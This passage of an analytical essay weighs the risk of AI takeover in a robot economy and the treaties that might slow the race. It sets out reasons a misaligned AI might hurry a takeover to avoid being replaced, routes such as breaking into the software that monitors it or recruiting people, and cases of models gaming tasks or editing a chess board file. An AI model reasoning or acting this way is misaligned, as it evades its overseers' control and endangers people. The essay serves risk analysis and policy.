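The main risk of waiting is that people might discover the AI's intentions or replace it. Suppose a takeover attempt has a 60% chance of working now and would have a 95% chance a year later, with many more robots. If there is a 20% chance that people discover the AI's intentions or replace it during that year, waiting gives it a 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% chance of success, compared with 60% for acting now. If the chance of discovery or replacement exceeds about 37%, the AI does better by acting now.

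Fear of replacement could be the stronger reason to hurry. Companies routinely retire old models, and Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that companies would have reason to retire even a model that is only partly misaligned. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth less to the owner than a new system with 80% overlap. The old system would then have little to gain from cooperating. Shulman likewise told Patel that some AIs might attempt a takeover early so that a later generation wouldn't replace them.

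A race would shorten the time each AI system has before it is replaced. If rivals pushed a company to replace its best model every six months, a misaligned model couldn't count on still being in use when a robot build-up finished several years later. It might make a rash takeover attempt instead, so faster replacement could make attempts more frequent but each one less likely to succeed. A failed attempt that people noticed could also persuade governments of the danger.

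Agent-4 avoids this problem by giving its successor its own goals. It also holds back on research that would let anything else replace it. Its individual copies don't mind being shut down, as long as the group continues. An AI that could reliably give its successor its own goals would have no need to hurry. But it would have to control another mind's goals precisely, which human researchers don't know how to do. In the story, Agent-4 does this with 300,000 copies that think at 60 times human speed.

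### Takeover without robots

Shulman doesn't think a takeover has to wait for robots. He told Patel that he would emphasise computer security, because the software that trains, monitors and restrains an AI runs on computers that the AI might learn to break into. It could then stop obeying its developers without their knowing. To gain power outside the data centre, it could steal money and hire people, threaten to cause enormous harm, or offer a country that was losing the AI race advanced technology in exchange for workers and a safe place for its computers.

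In all these cases, people would do the physical work. Shulman compared this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which a small number of Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire with a force made up mostly of its local enemies. The Spanish later subjugated their allies too. Patel hoped that no government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman answered that each government would worry that another would accept the AI's offer.

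He also thinks a takeover would be very hard. Large data centres are easy to find and attack. The AI systems would have to plot while producing work that people rated highly, including good plans for stopping a robot rebellion. No human conspirators have had to work under such close supervision. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. That estimate covers every route to a takeover, so we can't use it to tell how much robots add to the risk.

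If an AI could take over by recruiting or threatening people, keeping robots away from it wouldn't be enough to prevent a takeover. The fourth premise could still be true in a weaker form, since robots would give the AI an additional route and remove its need for human allies. But robots would make less difference if people's other defences were weaker. If an AI had a 90% chance of success without robots, they could add at most ten percentage points.

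### Robots with many owners

Robots could also make a takeover harder. If thousands of companies and dozens of governments owned them, and different AI systems ran them, one misaligned system would face much better equipped opponents. Police robots, repair crews and factories still under human control could help people resist an attack and recover from it.

A misaligned AI could try to recruit the other systems, but it would then have to share what it gained. Suppose sole control of the world is worth 1 to each of two AIs, and control of half is worth 0.5. If cooperating with people is also worth 0.5, neither AI gains from a joint takeover, even one certain to work. Carlsmith argues that, in general, an AI should expect less for its own goals if it needs partners with different ones. He also notes that people writing about AI risk have mostly neglected this case and concentrated on a single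 dominant system.

This defence depends on the systems having different faults. If a thousand owners all bought their AI from the same two or three developers, one flaw in training could affect most of the robots. Even different systems might cooperate, as Agent-5 and its Chinese rival do. Shulman warns that using some AIs to police others fails if all of them would rather take over and can find a way to act together.

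### Whether trade or legal rights could keep the peace

Another approach is to make cooperation worth more to the AI. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law now makes it worth less, because it treats an AI as property that its owner can delete and whose earnings the owner keeps. In their model of this situation, humans and AIs each get 3,000 if neither side attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

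Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no courts left, or nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each bargain gives both sides 3, and the bargains can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would get from a successful attack.

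That result holds only if the AI is patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out *discounting* (giving less weight to later benefits) and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each bargain counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is better again. An AI that expected its owner to replace it next year might discount far more heavily.

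Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein explain how it could, even if AIs became better than people at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to live and the AI could then use every chip for something more valuable.

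AIs need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if an AI is short of it. The AI would then have a reason to take the power stations and let people starve. A robot economy looks close to this case, because in Binder's model its growth is limited by power, as well as by metals and machine tools. Salib and Goldstein also say that people's present advantage is in physical work, but robots would do that work, including maintaining servers. Robots could therefore make takeover more valuable to an AI and cooperation less valuable.

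War would still be wasteful. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40% of the total to each side, so both do better with an equal split. But if a robot build-up raised the AI's chance of winning to 90%, fighting would be worth 72% to the AI, and people could keep at most 28% by agreement. An AI that expects its position to keep improving also has little reason to promise never to ask for more.

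A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that even an AI that could take over easily might get more of what it wants by trading and growing rich within the law. People rarely try to overthrow everyone whose values differ from their own. Another commenter expected a misaligned AI to place almost no value on any future in which humans kept control, because its values would hardly overlap with ours. In the table, this would make $C$ close to 0, and the AI would gamble on even a small chance of success.

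Giving AIs rights could make a takeover more likely if an AI used its earnings to buy factories and weapons. *Consider granting AIs freedom* admits that giving AIs legal autonomy in response to signs of misalignment "appears risky". A reader of *Beyond Control*, which also favours AI rights, objected that an economy run by AIs could soon outgrow humanity and ignore it. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, and would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely or keep their activities private. They think AIs would obey to avoid losing property and contracts. This may work while people can enforce the penalties, but a large robot workforce could make enforcement impossible.

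### What present models can tell us

The evidence about motives is indirect, because nobody has observed a model choosing whether to take over a robot economy. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals and hid their actions from testers.

A much simpler system showed in 2016 how training can go wrong. Researchers at OpenAI wanted it to win races in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, but they trained it by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, it circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets again and again, which earned it more points than human players usually got.

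In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told language models to beat a strong chess program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, sometimes tried to change the file that stored the board position instead of trying to win by legal moves.

Both cases support the claim that AI systems can pursue success in ways their developers didn't intend, but neither shows a system with a long-term goal that controlling the world would help it achieve. Wanting a high score on today's task could stay a short-term goal, like fetching the coffee. A model that came to care about its scores far into the future would be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to seek control of the grading.

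### Limits on what robots can do

Governments could also limit what anyone who gained control of the robots could do with them. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from hostile control. They worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker who found a weakness shared by many such robots could turn them all against the people around them.

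Their attacker is usually a foreign government or a criminal group, though they also mention a rogue AI. Many of the machines would already be inside homes, offices and ports, so the defenders would have no border to guard. The paper proposes several limits on robot design:

- Robots would run on narrow AI made for their particular tasks, with no AGI in their controllers.
- AGI could not write or install a robot's control software unless a person approved and supervised it.
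- Robots would take software updates only while parked and wired to an authorised charging station.
- They would ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers, who could always steer them away from danger.
- Some would have limits on their speed, strength and range of movement.
- They would respond to signals that kept them out of sensitive places, and would shut down safely if they malfunctioned.

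Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to justify every ability they give a robot, because a hijacked humanoid can do much more damage than a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner.

These measures reduce an attacker's means and opportunity, but they would probably work better against an outside hacker than against an AI that people had put in charge of production. An AI that ran the factories might design the charging stations, write the updates and persuade tired supervisors to approve them. Limiting each robot to specialised work wouldn't stop it either if the robots could together do every necessary job. The rule that a person must approve control software could still help if reviewers could understand the software and had time to read it.

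A ban on AGI in robot controllers would also rule out some of the robots that competitors are racing to build. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make robots dangerous are often the ones that make them useful. They find that few, if any, comprehensive limits on combinations of abilities would avoid putting economic competitiveness at risk. They would ban armed, general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use but might allow armies to have them. But a misaligned AI in charge of an army's robots would be at least as dangerous as one in charge of civilian robots.

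Vermeer and colleagues also expect enforcement to be difficult. Some manufacturers would break the rules secretly, and others would follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Inspectors would have far too many robots to check. They want governments to start now, while designs and standards are still easy to change.

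## Whether rivals could agree to slow down

Safer robot designs would do little good if one country adopted them and its rivals did not. The fifth premise is that agreements will not stop the race in time. An agreement is stable only if each side prefers it to racing, each can catch the other cheating early enough to respond, and an honest side whose rival breaks the agreement ends up no worse off than if it had never signed.

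The earlier example of two countries facing a 5% risk of disaster shows how much inspections could change. Each country gets 0 if both hold back, 5 on average if it builds alone, and −4.5 if both build. Suppose one country secretly builds, and with probability $q$ the other notices in time and starts building too. The cheat can then expect

$$5(1 - q) - 4.5q$$

which is less than 0 if $q$ is above about 53%. Inspections that caught slightly more than half of all violations in time would therefore make honesty the better choice. The honest side has more to lose, because it gets −14 if it notices too late. If its rival is certain to cheat and inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it in time, the honest side can expect −5.45, compared with −4.5 from racing openly. It shouldn't sign if it is sure of being cheated, but good inspections make that mistake fairly cheap.

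### What happened in the war games

While preparing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team ran war games in which about ten people played the American president, the Chinese Communist Party, the heads of AI companies, the public and the AI systems. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that leaders strongly wanted some kind of deal in probably most of the games. They worried about misalignment and unemployment, and about the other country building weapons and robots first. But they couldn't agree on a deal without a way to check for secret data centres.

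The team had run about 100 games by July 2026, when Kokotajlo described more results in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Most games start a few months before AI can automate AI research and cover about a year. They usually end with superintelligent systems that could easily take over if misaligned, because each side keeps giving its AIs more to do to beat the other. In a good number of games, the United States and China agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually too late, and often after an AI had escaped from one. In one game, the AI systems of several companies recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster.

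About ten games began with both governments already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. Some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, the countries restricted computing power without checking how researchers used it, and made little progress on alignment. A new American government then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

These results don't show how likely a deal is. Kokotajlo's team wrote the starting situation, the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned, and no player risks losing a real election or country. Some of the games were also research for *AI 2027*, so they are not independent support for it. The games are more useful for finding problems that a planner might miss. For example, three or four games ended with an international agreement in force, a government secretly breaking it with smuggled chips, and a rogue AI hiding on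 scattered laptops. An agreement that dealt only with honest governments and known data centres would have failed in all of these games.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published a detailed proposal for a deal to slow AI development, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They call it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, just before AI research would have become fully automated. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and the two countries hold it there while they work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

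The plan has four principles. Countries would gain time by forbidding the use of AI to improve AI at runaway speed. Companies would publish nearly everything that happens in the data centres where they train new systems, although ordinary customers' conversations would stay private and the finished models would not be free to download. Many companies in many countries would have AI systems of similar quality. Progress would be reversible, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the computing power they had built since signing it.

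Under Plan A, neither country would have to trust the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how each could check on the other. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed data centre. The team estimates that sales records and the huge power demands of data centres would reveal about 98.5% of existing chips. Devices in the data centres would show each country what the other was doing. Alexander thinks these devices could be ready in one or two years. The first ones would cost a few billion dollars, and the devices would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

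A cheat could still hide the remaining 1.5% of chips. The team calculated that a hypothetical secret Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric station would take more than a decade to reach runaway progress. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the big open projects to do it in months. That is a good reply to the claim that secret projects make agreements pointless, because the same assumption makes having no agreement even more dangerous. But the reply depends on progress continuing to need large amounts of computing.

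Other researchers agree that chips are worth checking. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by United Nations scientific advisers, notes that computing power is measurable and that few companies have much of it. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if each side let the other in, governments could immediately begin physical inspections, with foreign inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, would probably not be enough against a determined cheat.

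Chip smuggling makes an agreement to slow down even harder to verify. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers have supplied some anyway. Kokotajlo worries that China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove where all its chips are, which could lead American officials to suspect a secret project. He favors either enforcing the restrictions properly or dropping them.

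Plan A also limits physical growth, which makes it unusually relevant to robots. By the early 2030s, growth is so fast that governments agree to let the economy no more than about double each year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the terms, under which countries let their production of robots and computing power grow at most fourfold a year and allow AI-run industry only in special zones open to inspectors. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000.

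A permit at that price would make cheating tempting. With the permit, the robot in Binder's estimate would take nearly eleven months to pay for itself, instead of six weeks. A factory owner who secretly built robots without permits would save most of the cost of each one.

Critics say the deal is too vague about what it forbids. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the deal mostly lets countries see what the others are doing, then leaves them to threaten and bargain until they ban whatever enough powerful nations consider unsafe. Kokotajlo broadly accepts this description. He thinks governments couldn't agree on detailed rules in advance, and that openness lets rival companies and outside scientists point out dangers that a captive regulator would miss. He worries most that regulators will see everything and still approve something disastrous.

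The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if that happened. So Plan A's supporters mostly accept the fifth premise as a forecast, and dispute only the idea that nothing can be done about it.

### What happens if the deal collapses

Of the three conditions, the hardest for Plan A to meet is that an agreement must not make a later race worse. The number of chips keeps growing during the deal, so if the countries start racing again, they can race faster than before. Plan A's answer is what its supporters call mutually assured compute destruction. New chips would stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without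 bombing either country's home territory.

Davidson doubts that leaders would destroy a rival's chips to punish cheating. With nuclear weapons, each side knows that the other will probably retaliate, since a country that has been attacked has little left to lose. But a country that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. A cheat might bet that nobody would accept mass poverty to punish it. Kokotajlo accepts that the economic damage would be huge, and wants it to be, so that countries don't threaten one another's data centres over tariffs. But he agrees that leaders might hesitate if the danger looked moderate.

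If rivals did hesitate, the result could be extremely dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The Plan A team thinks each tenfold increase makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast, so a hundredfold increase would make it about 25 times as fast. On that estimate, a year's progress would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Davidson would rather limit new data centres and let software improve, because anyone who broke that deal would still have to spend years building data centres.

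Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to produce unexpected goals than more copies of a familiar kind. The reviewer of Plan A adds that researchers would know more about alignment by 2033, which might make a faster race less dangerous than Davidson fears. Nobody knows how much they would learn, but a short deal would give them less time, so the argument against stockpiling chips seems stronger to anyone who expects one.

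Robots have the same problem, because every year of the deal adds robots and factories that a country could use in a new race if the deal ended. Plan A includes provisions for the robots to destroy themselves, or for the rival to bomb them, but the reviewer wonders how reliable these provisions would be. A government would also find it difficult to wreck machines that were by then growing its people's food and repairing their power lines.

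### A complete halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, think Plan A's kind of progress is too risky. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes stopping the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need approval. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

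The proposal also bans research that would make AI more capable. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in four years a permitted training run would achieve as much as one 81 times larger does now, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. They dislike banning research but see no other way to make limits on chips last.

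Plan A does nearly the opposite by having companies publish their methods. A critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's forum announcement argued that this would help someone discover an algorithm so efficient that regulating data centres no longer mattered. The critic would instead share advances only with vetted researchers and place American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another commenter asked what would happen if those researchers found such an algorithm, since both governments would know about it and each could secretly run it on a small number of chips. The critic answered that secrecy would at least delay the discovery.

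The two proposals differ mainly because their supporters expect different things from treaties. Kokotajlo doesn't think a complete halt would last, and wants to use the time to solve alignment before the agreement falls apart. He said he might support a halt if convinced that deals could hold for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may be neither trustworthy nor clever enough to solve alignment, so building it to get its help is a gamble.

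A halt would deal with robots indirectly. It would allow single-purpose systems, such as self-driving cars, and the continued use of existing AI in factories. But a robot economy needs AI that can do every job from mining to assembly. If present systems can't do that and nobody is allowed to build better ones, the industrial explosion wouldn't start. Scher and colleagues admit there isn't the political will for their treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps.

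### Limiting robots, factories or the AI that runs them

An agreement could limit the number of robots, the factories that make them, or the AI that directs them. To limit the number of robots, governments would first have to agree on what a robot is. A welding arm, a driverless tractor and a humanoid have little in common except that a computer moves them. Governments would then have to divide the total among countries. An equal number per person would give China about four robots for every American one. A limit based on what each country already had would probably favour China too, since it leads in factory robots. The reviewer of Plan A calls the limit on robots the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and suggests leaving it out at first and adding it a year or two later.

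Counting robots would also miss the most dangerous way to cheat. A country could declare every one of its robots, use them all to build houses, and send them new software on the day it went to war. Both armies in Ukraine have turned hobby drones into weapons simply by attaching explosives. Vermeer and colleagues propose limiting what a robot can physically do, which would help, but construction robots strong enough to lift beams could still carry ammunition.

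Secretly building extra robots is slower, so inspectors would have longer to notice. Suppose two countries start with the same number of robots, and one keeps to fourfold growth a year while the other secretly grows eightfold. The cheating country would have about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival after six months and twice as many after a year. Inspections every few months would probably reveal the cheating long before it gave that country a decisive advantage.

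Factories are easier to watch because they show up in satellite images, use a lot of electricity, and mostly take a year or more to build. Special zones like those in Plan A would give inspectors fewer places to visit. But any car plant could be converted to make robots, as Kokotajlo's own account of the build-up assumes, and satellite images don't show what an existing plant is making, so inspectors would need to be at the gates.

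An agreement to slow down should probably begin with the AI, because it depends on chips that come from very few factories, and without a capable AI to direct them, robots could only repeat fixed tasks. Limiting the AI works best while it runs in large data centres. If a good enough system could run inside each robot, the chips would be spread over millions of machines, and the MIRI limit of 16 chips would be hard to apply because there might be no more than one chip in any place.

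Limits on AI alone also wouldn't end the industrial race if they allowed AI as good as human experts, which is all Binder's robot economy requires. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. A country that expected this would have much the same reason to race as before. An agreement that caps AI at the human level therefore needs to limit factories or robots as well, whereas one that caps it well below that level may not.

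### Why the leader might refuse

The country that is ahead gives up the most by stopping. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is somewhat less likely than China to want a deal. American leaders may take the danger of losing control of AI more seriously, but they can also tell themselves that they are winning. He thinks China's leaders probably don't worry much about losing control and expect their position to improve with time. He expects them to become interested in a deal if they realise they can't catch up in AI.

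He tries to persuade American officials to sign anyway by pointing to the same three dangers as Katzke and Futerman: losing control of the system, a coup by whoever commands it, and an attack by a frightened rival. People who dismiss one of these dangers may still accept another. The argument is least persuasive to the few people who could expect to control the winning system, and some of them would be making the decision.

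Robots could make an agreement to slow down easier to reach. The United States leads in AI software and China leads in factories, so each has something the other fears. A deal that limited only software or only robots would require the country that leads in it to give up its advantage. A deal covering both could be more balanced, although the two countries would have to agree on two sets of limits instead of one.

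A leader may also refuse because it expects the other side to cheat. Inspections could address this, but the leader would have to let foreign inspectors into its own data centres, where they might learn secrets. Kokotajlo wants more money for verification devices that would protect those secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes pilot projects for such systems, which could prove, for example, that certain chips only run finished models and don't train new ones.

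### What earlier arms control achieved

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that a country with a growing lead can agree to limits. The United States could have built more battleships than anyone else, but it accepted equality with Britain. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and France and Italy accepted less. The five countries scrapped ships and mostly stopped building new battleships for a decade. They didn't need inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide.

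The Washington Naval Treaty had two weaknesses that a robot agreement would probably share. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build cruisers instead of battleships. Many Japanese officers also resented their country's smaller share, and Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving. Any fixed ratio of robots would invite the same complaint from whichever country grew faster.

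The Americans and Soviets first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test. Each side could count the other's launch silos and submarines by satellite, so they limited those. Neither could easily count the warheads inside a missile, and both soon put several warheads on one missile, so the total number of warheads kept rising. An agreement that limited robot factories but not their output could fail in the same way.

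Under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so American inspectors checked what left the plant. This is the best precedent for telling permitted robots from forbidden ones, but it covered only one factory on each side, and a robot agreement might have to cover thousands.

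The treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, had no inspections, and the Soviets went on to run an enormous secret programme. A laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Data centres and robots also look much the same whether their use is peaceful or military, since the same robot could build a school or a bunker.

Agreements also end. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Alexander cites this and the much shorter-lived nuclear deal with Iran to argue that a slowdown should reach its goal within a decade or two. Kokotajlo is hopeful that governments have a more selfish reason to limit AI than nuclear weapons, because their own AI could turn on them and they have little reason to fear that from their own warheads.

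Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a treaty. The rules of those talks let any one country block a decision. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the General Assembly for further talks, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. This is a discouraging precedent for military robots, which resemble autonomous weapons more than they resemble battleships. Autonomous weapons already work on battlefields, and their owners can change how independent they are by changing the software. The precedent is less relevant to chips, which governments can count.

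### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown. The American think tank IFP has made a similarly conditional proposal, in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. If companies crossed that line, governments would encourage them to move computing power and staff to other work, such as applying the AI they already had.

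Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In November Amodei proposed US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs. The government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his proposal is far milder than Plan A or the MIRI treaty.

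*Axios* reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has got the government to write rules in its favour. Sacks has a point about the assessments and evaluators, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford more easily than a start-up can. But the compulsory wait and the power to block training would mostly affect the leading companies themselves. Legislators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest training runs and letting a public agency, rather than the companies, decide what counts as safe.

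The support of so many company heads is some evidence against the fifth premise. It doesn't show what they would do under a binding limit that made them lose their lead, and most of these proposals concern AI research, not factories. Kokotajlo is encouraged by how fast governments can change their minds. He notes that the Trump administration went from rejecting almost all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the release of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because that would make its offer more believable.

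### What China has said

China's official documents support international rules for AI but don't propose a slowdown like Plan A's. The Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, says AI should always remain under human control. It also objects to countries using technological monopolies and trade barriers to hold back others' AI, an obvious reference to American limits on chip sales. A December 2021 position paper on military AI asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

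China said at the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could learn to go beyond what their makers intended. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave China free to build nearly all the military robots its newspapers have been calling for. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden did agree on one narrow limit in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

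These statements suggest that Beijing would find an offer of easier access to American chips attractive. But Kokotajlo expects China to want a slowdown once it sees that America's advantage in computing power will keep it behind, and selling it more chips would weaken that reason to sign.
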